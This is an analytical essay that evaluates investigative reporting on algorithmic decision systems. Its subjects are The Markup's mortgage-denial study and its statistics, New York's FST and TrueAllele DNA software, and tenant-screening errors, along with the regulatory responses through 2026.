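These percentages come from odds ratios, although The Markup expressed them as likelihoods. The odds of denial are the number of applicants denied divided by the number approved. If lenders denied 10 of every 100 white applicants, the odds would be 10/90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.2 for similar Black applicants, which is a probability of 0.2/1.2, or 16.7 percent. Black applicants would then be 67 percent more likely to be denied, not 80 percent.

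| Group | Odds ratio | Denials per 100, if lenders deny 10 of 100 similar white applicants | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 1.4 | 13.5 | 35% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.5 | 14.3 | 43% |
| Native American | 1.7 | 15.9 | 59% |
| Black | 1.8 | 16.7 | 67% |

The difference matters more when denials are common. If lenders turned down half of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 would mean 64 denials per 100 Black applicants, an increase of only 29 percent. Martinez also reported that people with debt ratios of 50 percent or more were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy ratios. This cannot be a ratio of probabilities unless lenders deny fewer than 3 percent of the healthy group, because otherwise the denial rate for the high-debt group would exceed 100 percent. The main article did include a graphic that converted the racial figures into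 denials per 100 applicants.

### Cities and lenders

Martinez ran the model separately for 959 metropolitan and smaller urban areas. Most had too few applications, and only 91 gave reliable results. In 89 of those, at least one group had an odds ratio of 1.5 or more, his cutoff for a disparity. The national ratio for Latino applicants was below that cutoff. In Chicago, the ratio for Black applicants was 2.5. Minneapolis was the only area where all four groups fared worse than white applicants.

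He also tested 72 large lenders and named seven whose odds of denying Black or Latino applicants were at least twice those for similar white applicants. Three belonged to the country's largest home builders. All seven said they followed the law. Fairway Independent Mortgage said its own analysis, which controlled for credit, had found no significant disparity.

### Classic FICO and the underwriting software

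The article's explanation for the disparities centered on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally founded companies that buy about half of American mortgages. Lenders who want to sell them loans have to follow their rules. In 2021 those rules required a credit score of at least 620 from a model called Classic FICO.

Classic FICO relies on data from the 1990s. It doesn't reward people for paying rent and phone bills on time, but it lowers their score if an unpaid bill goes to a debt collector. Critics say this harms people of color, who have had less access to traditional credit. Even the company behind Classic FICO had lobbied for a switch to one of the newer scores. In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie and Freddie, announced that lenders could use a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, instead.

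Applications also go through Fannie's or Freddie's automated underwriting software, which recommends whether to approve them. The software does not use race, but it considers factors that differ between racial groups, such as savings and employment. Its formulas are secret, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removes the software's recommendations and applicants' credit scores from the mortgage data it publishes. Martinez could therefore control for which program a lender used, but not for its recommendation. Lenders can overrule the software, and many also run their own.

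The study thus measured the combined result of the score, the software and the lender's judgment. The headline's "secret bias" in algorithms is a plausible explanation, but the regression did not test it.

The article's main example shows how hard these causes are to separate. Crystal Marie and Eskias McDaniels, a Black couple with good credit and six-figure salaries, were about to buy a house in Charlotte when their loan officer told them the underwriting department had rejected them about 15 times. The stated reason was that Crystal Marie was a contractor, although white co-workers who were also contractors had mortgages. The lender, loanDepot, denied that race played a part. The couple got the loan after her employer intervened, so the study would have counted their application as approved.

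### The missing credit scores

The industry's main objection was that the analysis lacked credit scores and credit histories. Scores affect lenders' decisions and differ between racial groups, so leaving them out could exaggerate the disparity. For the kinds of loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, Black applicants had a median score of 724, about 35 points below that of white applicants. Lenders also cited credit history in 33 percent of denials of Black applicants and 21 percent of denials of white applicants.

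The Markup replied that trade groups had themselves opposed the collection and release of this information. It also cited the bureau's analysis of the confidential scores, in which Black applicants were 50 to 120 percent more likely to be denied than white applicants with the same score. But that comparison controlled only for the score, and Martinez's model controlled for nearly everything except the score, so neither measures the disparity with all of these factors controlled at once.

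Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, three Federal Reserve economists, did that in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), using confidential data from 2018 and 2019. They controlled for credit scores, both ratios and the software's recommendations. Lenders had denied about 18 percent of Black applicants, more than twice the white rate. With the controls, the difference from white applicants shrank to 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. In the example above, an odds ratio of 1.8 is a difference of almost 7 points. The comparison is rough, because the economists also included government-backed loans, but it suggests that the missing information accounted for much of the disparity The Markup reported.

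They thought even the remaining difference overstated unequal treatment. The lenders that were strictest with white applicants had the largest unexplained disparities, and the least strict had almost none. One would expect this pattern if some lenders apply tougher standards to things the data omit, such as savings.

Other researchers with fuller data also found that a disparity remained. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* (2022) reports that an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, put it at 2 to 3 points. The Minneapolis Fed's *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities* found that differences in approval persisted after controlling for the reasons lenders gave.

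Bhutta and his co-authors asked whether lenders treat applicants with the same risk factors differently because of race. They did not address whether the risk factors are fair, which was the larger complaint in Martinez and Kirchner's article. The software recommended approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants, even after the economists controlled for the risks they could see. They attributed the remaining gap to risks they could not see, since the software does not use race. Outsiders cannot check whether those factors are needed to predict default.

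The Mortgage Bankers Association also criticized The Markup for leaving out government-backed loans, which help people with low credit scores and small down payments. But regulators often study those loans separately from conventional ones. Martinez also found that lenders approved about 75 percent of white applicants for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, compared with almost 65 percent of Black applicants.

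### Official response and awards

The study influenced public debate. In October 2021 Rohit Chopra, the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cited its 80 percent figure as federal officials announced a campaign against redlining, the practice of denying services to minority neighborhoods. The Markup's *Markup Investigation Cited by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement* (2021) reports that he also criticized the industry's response. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, warned lenders to examine their formulas or risk investigation, according to The Markup's *Legislators, Regulators Call for Additional Scrutiny of Mortgage Lending Industry* (2021).

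"Denied" won first place in the National Headliner Awards for online investigative reporting by a digital-only website. Headliner Awards' *2022* (2022) lists Martinez, Kirchner and Malena Carollo as the winners. The judges wrote that the investigation had found the industry's lending to be discriminatory, contrary to the industry's claim. That conclusion is stronger than the data support.

In May, Roush (2022) reported in *WSJ, Businessweek among Deadline Club 2022 winners* that the same three journalists had won the Deadline Club's award for reporting by independent digital media. Carollo shares both prizes for the series, but only Martinez and Kirchner are credited with the main article.

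*ONA announces 165 finalists in the 2022 Online Journalism Awards* (Online News Association, 2022) lists "Denied" as a finalist for Excellence in Social Justice Reporting, Portfolio. Al Jazeera Digital won that category for a project on Canada's Highway of Tears.

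## DNA software and tenant screening examined through court records

Much of Kirchner's evidence on DNA software and the background checks that landlords buy came from lawsuits, testimony and computer code that surfaced in criminal cases. She did not have thousands of records in a common format, which her teams needed to compare insurance premiums and mortgage decisions. Court records can show that a system failed and how it happened, but not how often it fails, because the people who end up in court are not a representative sample.

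### Tiny and mixed DNA samples

In September 2017, ProPublica and The New York Times published Kirchner's investigation of the DNA laboratory in the New York City chief medical examiner's office. The lab was known for analyzing difficult samples, and about 50 other jurisdictions paid it $1,100 for each one they sent. Pacific Standard also published the full text as *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*. Negligence was an accusation by defense lawyers, and ProPublica's headline called the techniques "disputed."

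DNA labs compare people at a set of locations where DNA varies. At each location a person has two variants, one from each parent, so a bloodstain from one person shows at most two. A gun that several people have handled may show five or six, and the analyst has to work out how many people touched it and which variants came from the same person. People often share variants, so even the number of people is uncertain. Bruce Budowle, an architect of the FBI's national DNA database, testified that a mixture from five people can look like a mixture from three.

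Very small samples are also prone to error. Labs copy DNA in cycles, each of which can double the amount. If a sample starts with only a few cells, some of a person's variants may not show up, and a trace of contamination may look like a real variant. The FBI and other public labs used 28 cycles. In 2006 the New York lab began running 31 on tiny samples, a method called high-sensitivity testing. The three extra cycles produce up to eight times as much DNA, but they also magnify these errors.

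The lab's director had told state regulators in 2005 that it would not copy DNA samples smaller than 20 picograms (trillionths of a gram), about three cells' worth. Kirchner described a case in which the lab copied a 14.15-picogram sample from a gun. The lab first considered the sample unsuitable for testing, then tested it at the request of police and a prosecutor, and matched it to a man named Johnny Morgan. Morgan's conviction also rested on witness testimony.

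### How a likelihood ratio works

The lab's second method was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program for interpreting mixtures that two of its scientists, Theresa Caragine and Adele Mitchell, invented. FST considered how much DNA the mixture contained, how many people had contributed, how much information was probably missing or contaminated, and how common each variant was in different racial or ethnic groups. It then compared the mixture with the suspect's DNA and gave a likelihood ratio:

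LR = probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the evidence if the suspect did not

Suppose a lab would find a set of variants in a DNA sample 80 percent of the time if the suspect had contributed to it, and 2 percent of the time if a stranger had instead. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.02, or 40. A ratio below 1 favors the suspect. Caragine and Mitchell testified in 2012 that about a third of FST's results favored defendants.

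The numbers can become enormous because the software multiplies the ratios from separate locations. A ratio of 3.3 at each of 15 locations comes to about 60 million. Errors multiply too, so if each of the 15 ratios were 10 percent too high, the final number would be about four times too high.

People often misread a likelihood ratio as the probability that the DNA is the suspect's. Kirchner's article makes this mistake in its main example, the case of Mayer Herskovic. In December 2013 a group of Hasidic men beat Taj Patterson, a Black student, in Brooklyn and blinded him in one eye. The lab recovered 97.9 picograms of DNA from Patterson's sneaker, some of it his own, and FST gave a ratio of 133 for Herskovic. According to the article, this meant the rest of the DNA was 133 times more likely than not to be Herskovic's, which would be a probability of over 99 percent.

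The probability that the DNA was Herskovic's depends on the other evidence as well as the ratio. If he had been one of 1,001 equally plausible men before the test, a ratio of 133 would raise the odds that the DNA was his from 1:1,000 to 133:1,000, a probability of about 12 percent. With only ten other plausible men, the probability would be 93 percent. Two confidential informants had given police Herskovic's name, but neither testified. No witness identified him at trial, and no other physical evidence linked him to the attack. A judge convicted him and sentenced him to four years in prison. His appeal was pending when the article appeared.

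Herskovic's lawyer planned to argue that the lab had never tested FST on a community as closely related as the Hasidic Jews of Williamsburg. If many of Herskovic's neighbors share his variants, the evidence is more probable without him, so the bottom half of the ratio is larger and 133 is too high. FST's inventors had acknowledged that the program did not account for shared DNA among people in a mixture, especially relatives.

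### What defense experts found

From 2012 to 2014, lawyers from the Legal Aid Society challenged both methods at a hearing in Brooklyn. They could not get the FST code, so their experts criticized the program's design and testing. Budowle objected that FST assumed all mixtures of the same size had lost information, or picked up contamination, in the same way. He also complained that the lab had relied too much on clean saliva in its tests, even though weather and time degrade real evidence. The inventors conceded a 30 percent margin of error in measuring the amount of DNA, one of the program's main inputs.

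Ranajit Chakraborty, who had voted for both methods as a member of the state's DNA Subcommittee, testified that he would now vote against FST. Judge Mark Dwyer excluded the results of both methods in November 2014. Almost all other judges continued to allow FST evidence.

Defense lawyers finally got access to the code in mid-2016, when Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the lab to show it to lawyers for Kevin Johnson, a defendant in a federal case. Police had arrested Johnson after finding two guns in socks in his ex-girlfriend's apartment, and FST gave ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. The defense's expert, the computer scientist Nathaniel Adams, found that FST dropped some data from its calculations, which users would not necessarily know, and that this affected the ratio unpredictably. He wrote that the program's correctness "should be seriously questioned" until it was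 tested more rigorously.

The lab dismissed Adams's criticisms as stylistic. But *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* describes the function that discarded data as contrary to the method the lab had presented in testimony and peer-reviewed papers. If that account is right, the lab's dismissal is hard to accept. Adams had not shown, however, that FST gave a wrong answer about Johnson. Discarding data raises the ratio if the data point away from a defendant and lowers it if they point toward him. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before the hearing on whether to admit it, and Johnson still pleaded guilty.

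The lab estimated that it had used high-sensitivity testing in 3,450 cases over 11 years and FST in 1,350 cases over six. Some cases may be in both totals, so adding them could count those cases twice. The totals also don't show how often the methods produced errors. Defense lawyers told Kirchner that most defendants with unfavorable FST results pleaded guilty, which makes it harder to find out how a mistake would have affected them.

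Timothy Kupferschmid, the lab's chief, defended both methods as valid and well tested. At the start of 2017, the lab had replaced FST with STRmix, a commercial program, and high-sensitivity testing with a new chemical kit. He attributed the change to new FBI standards and compared it to trading a working pickup truck for a better one. The lab also raised its minimum DNA sample to 37.5 picograms.

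### The release of the code

Caproni's order allowed Johnson's defense to examine the code but not to share it. The medical examiner's office refused ProPublica's July 2017 public records request, citing the security of its computer systems. On September 25, with help from a Yale Law School clinic, ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order. The lab did not oppose the motion, though it continued to defend FST. Caproni granted the motion in October, and ProPublica posted the code online, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

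That article, also by Kirchner, described an affidavit in which Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the lab, wrote that soon after the lab began using FST in 2011, the staff found a problem in its math that could skew results. They took the program offline and had portions rewritten. The lab ran a "performance check" on the new version but did not repeat the full validation, and it did not tell the state commission that oversees crime labs. The commission's DNA Subcommittee had recommended FST in 2010 without seeing any code.

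Kirchner was a finalist for local reporting in the Deadline Club's 2018 awards for "The Big Problems With Testing Tiny Bits of DNA." ProPublica also used that title for a video on the New York tests. Deadline Club's *2018 Awards Winners* (2018) lists Bryan Walsh and Lisa Collins of The Bridge as the winners, for an article on rising seas in Brooklyn. Kirchner had also reported for ProPublica that police in Florida and other states were building private DNA databases, partly from samples volunteered by people they did not suspect of any crime.

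### TrueAllele and the case for secrecy

TrueAllele is a commercial program that does the same kind of work as FST. Kirchner first covered it in ProPublica's *Where Traditional DNA Testing Fails, Algorithms Take Over*, which describes how its maker, Cybergenetics, attracted customers by offering free preliminary results. She returned to it in The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). By then TrueAllele had been used in more than 850 criminal cases, and defense lawyers had recently tried and failed 20 times to see its code. In February 2021, judges in a New Jersey appeals court and a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered prosecutors to let defense experts examine the code under strict nondisclosure agreements.

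The Pennsylvania defendant, Lafon Ellis, denied owning a handgun that police had found in a car. Cybergenetics experts testified that the gun probably carried DNA from four people, and gave a figure of 21.4 trillion for the match with Ellis.

Prosecutors argued that TrueAllele used widely accepted mathematics and that opening the code would endanger the trade secrets of its maker, Cybergenetics. The company let either side in a case test the program, and defense teams had used it to help clear their clients. Cybergenetics' founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through all 170,000 lines of code. Defense lawyers disputed this.

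Two computer scientists countered in a declaration to the federal court that software averages six flaws per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, TrueAllele would have about 1,000 flaws. The estimate is a reason to examine the code, but it does not show that any flaw affects a result.

Kirchner's article also goes too far in stating that no one knows whether TrueAllele works. Researchers had published peer-reviewed studies of it without seeing the code, and running a program on samples from known people can show a lot about its accuracy. ProPublica had also tested COMPAS from the outside. But FST had been through validation studies too, and the discarded data was discovered only when Adams read the code. The article says that flaw tended to overestimate guilt, a stronger claim than Kirchner's 2017 report that its effect was unpredictable.

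### From housing data to lawsuits

"Locked Out," The Markup's series on tenant screening, began with a tip from a lawyer that some companies were giving rental applicants risk scores. Tenant-screening companies often assemble their reports automatically from court and credit records. Angwin recalled in The Markup's *An Algorithm Can Deny You Housing* (2020) that she and Kirchner wanted to find out whether these scores had the same problems as those in criminal justice. Kirchner sent records requests to 88 public housing authorities, asking for their contracts with screening companies and information on whom they had accepted and rejected. Of the 67 that responded, 46 used for-profit screeners. But privacy laws kept her from getting the kind of outcome data that had made the COMPAS study possible.

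The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires screening companies to use reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy," and people can sue over errors. Those lawsuits gave the reporters another way to investigate the companies. Mattu wrote a program that downloaded court complaints and highlighted words such as "landlord" and "apartment." Kirchner read several hundred lawsuits filed since 2010 and found about 150 that were relevant. She then worked with Matthew Goldstein of The New York Times on the main article, which the two newsrooms published on May 28, 2020.

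The Markup's *How We Investigated the Tenant Screening Industry* (2020) describes its collection of about 150 lawsuits from a decade as "a qualitative rather than a quantitative database." That is a small number for an industry worth $1 billion, but tenants have to discover an error and find a lawyer before they can sue, so many errors never reach a court. A complaint also gives only one side's account. Nearly all the concluded cases had settled, usually with an agreement not to discuss them, so judges rarely decided who was right.

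The Consumer Data Industry Association, the screening companies' trade group, replied that the errors were few compared with the number of reports and did not show a systemic problem. The Markup could not check this because the companies do not release their error rates.

### How a stranger's record reaches a landlord

The lawsuits were most useful for showing how the errors occur. In a typical mix-up:

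1. A screening company buys court records in bulk or copies them from public websites.
2. When someone applies for an apartment, software searches the records for the applicant's name. A loose search picks up nicknames and misspellings, but it also picks up other people.
3. If the software does not check the results against a birth date or address, or tolerates a mismatch, a stranger's record goes into the report.
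4. The landlord reads the report, or perhaps only a score or recommendation based on it, and turns the applicant down.

In one case, a company looking for Terrence Enright searched for "Enright, Ter*" and "Terrence, Enr*," where the asterisk stands for any further letters. It attached to him an eviction belonging to a Teri Enwright in another state. Neither search, as Angwin printed it, would find "Enwright," so the matching was probably looser than that, or one of the names contains a typo.

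The case of Marco Fernandez shows how many mismatches such a search can miss. Fernandez lived in Maryland, worked for the military and had a top-secret security clearance. According to his lawsuit, a report by the company RentGrow included a watch-list entry for Mario Fernandez Santana, a suspected terrorist or drug trafficker. The two men had different first names, birth dates and countries of residence, and only one had a second surname. Requiring matching birth dates would have kept the entry out. A landlord initially turned Fernandez down. RentGrow denied the allegations, and the case was still open in November 2021, as The Markup (2021) reported.

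Under a settlement with state attorneys general, the three big credit bureaus have since 2017 matched public records to people by name, address, and either birth date or Social Security number. Tenant screeners had no common standard. In a 2018 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that RealPage, another screening company, had required an exact match only for the last name.

Loose matching is riskier for groups with fewer surnames. *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), cites census figures showing that 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for the non-Hispanic white population. This makes mix-ups more likely for Hispanic applicants, though the figures do not show how many occur.

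Applicants can lose an apartment before an error in their screening report is fixed. A landlord who rejects someone over a report has to name the company that produced it but does not have to provide a copy. The applicant must get one from the company, which has 30 days to respond to a dispute.

### Records that outlive their cases

A screening report can also mislead when it identifies the right person. In The Markup's *When Zombie Data Costs You a Home* (2020), Kirchner explained why expunged records, which a court has ordered erased, keep reappearing. An arrest creates separate records at the police department, the court and the jail. The court may delete its record while the jail keeps its own, and a company that bought the court's file earlier may never update its copy.

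Brian Miller had three old felony convictions expunged in Arizona. When he applied for an apartment, his screening report listed all three and 26 more. According to his lawsuit, the screening company had taken his disciplinary violations from a prison website and reported them as felonies. RealPage paid more than $1 million in 2018 to settle a class action that accused it of reporting expunged records.

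Courts did not always side with the tenants. Rafaela Aldaco lost a place in a housing program over an altercation with a boyfriend almost 20 years earlier. She had pleaded guilty in exchange for probation, community service and the dismissal of her record. A federal judge and later an appeals court ruled that her plea counted as a conviction, so RentGrow could report it. Another judge dismissed Ethan Harter's suit against RealPage, whose report had listed a speeding ticket as a criminal offense without naming the charge. The judge considered the entry incomplete but technically accurate. Better software would not have changed the outcome in these two cases, because the law itself would have to change.

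Eric Ellman of the trade group said that its members do not report expunged or sealed records if they know about them. The companies often don't know that a record has been expunged or sealed. Pennsylvania's courts dealt with this by sending data brokers weekly updates and requiring them to make the changes. The courts audit the brokers and cut off those that do not comply. A legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia told Kirchner that he saw few such errors there.

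Eviction records cause similar trouble, since a filing can appear on reports for seven years even if the tenant won or paid the rent. Early in the pandemic, Kirchner warned in The Markup that tenants who fell behind on rent could end up with a filing on their reports even if they later paid. Some states, including California, Illinois and Minnesota, automatically seal certain eviction records. Ellman opposed sealing, arguing that unpaid rent raises costs for everyone else in a building.

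### What regulators did, and the rules in 2026

In December 2020, the FTC fined AppFolio, a screening company, $4.25 million over inaccurate reports. The Markup's *The Obscure Yet Powerful Tenant-Screening Industry Is Finally Getting Some Scrutiny* (2021) covers the fine but does not credit the outlet's own reporting for it. The series' influence on Congress is easier to document. Six Democratic senators cited The Markup 11 times in a March 2021 letter questioning the CFPB about tenant screening, according to The Markup's *Citing a Markup Investigation, Senators Question Regulators About Tenant Screening Oversight* (2021).

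That November, the CFPB warned in its advisory opinion that matching records by name alone violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A footnote cites Kirchner and Goldstein's article, along with two other sources, on how a bad report can make it harder to rent a home. The bureau based its discussion of matching on census research, court rulings and enforcement cases going back to 2014. In the CFPB's announcement, Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, called the opinion a "longstanding interpretation." The series helped describe the harm, but there is little evidence that it caused the bureau to act.

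In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the name-matching opinion, one of 67 guidance documents listed in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The bureau also withdrew a 2024 opinion on keeping duplicate and expunged records out of background checks. It said it would not enforce the withdrawn documents but might reinstate some, according to NT Lakis.

The law still requires reasonable procedures for accuracy, and the FTC still enforces it. In July 2026 RentGrow, which Fernandez and Aldaco had sued, agreed to pay $2.25 million to settle FTC allegations, according to MLex (2026). The settlement still needed a court's approval in mid-July, according to Orrick (2026). The FTC alleged that RentGrow had listed the same conviction or eviction case more than once, which made applicants' records look worse than they were. Kirchner had described lawsuits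 over such duplicates in 2020, but the accounts of the settlement do not link it to her work.

States may now matter more. The National Consumer Law Center's brief *What States Can Do* (2025) lists wrong-person matches and expunged records among the remaining problems. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Nationwide Shifts in Background Checks* (2026) discusses new requirements that Virginia was preparing for background-check companies in June 2026, along with proposals in Washington to change the Fair Credit Reporting Act.
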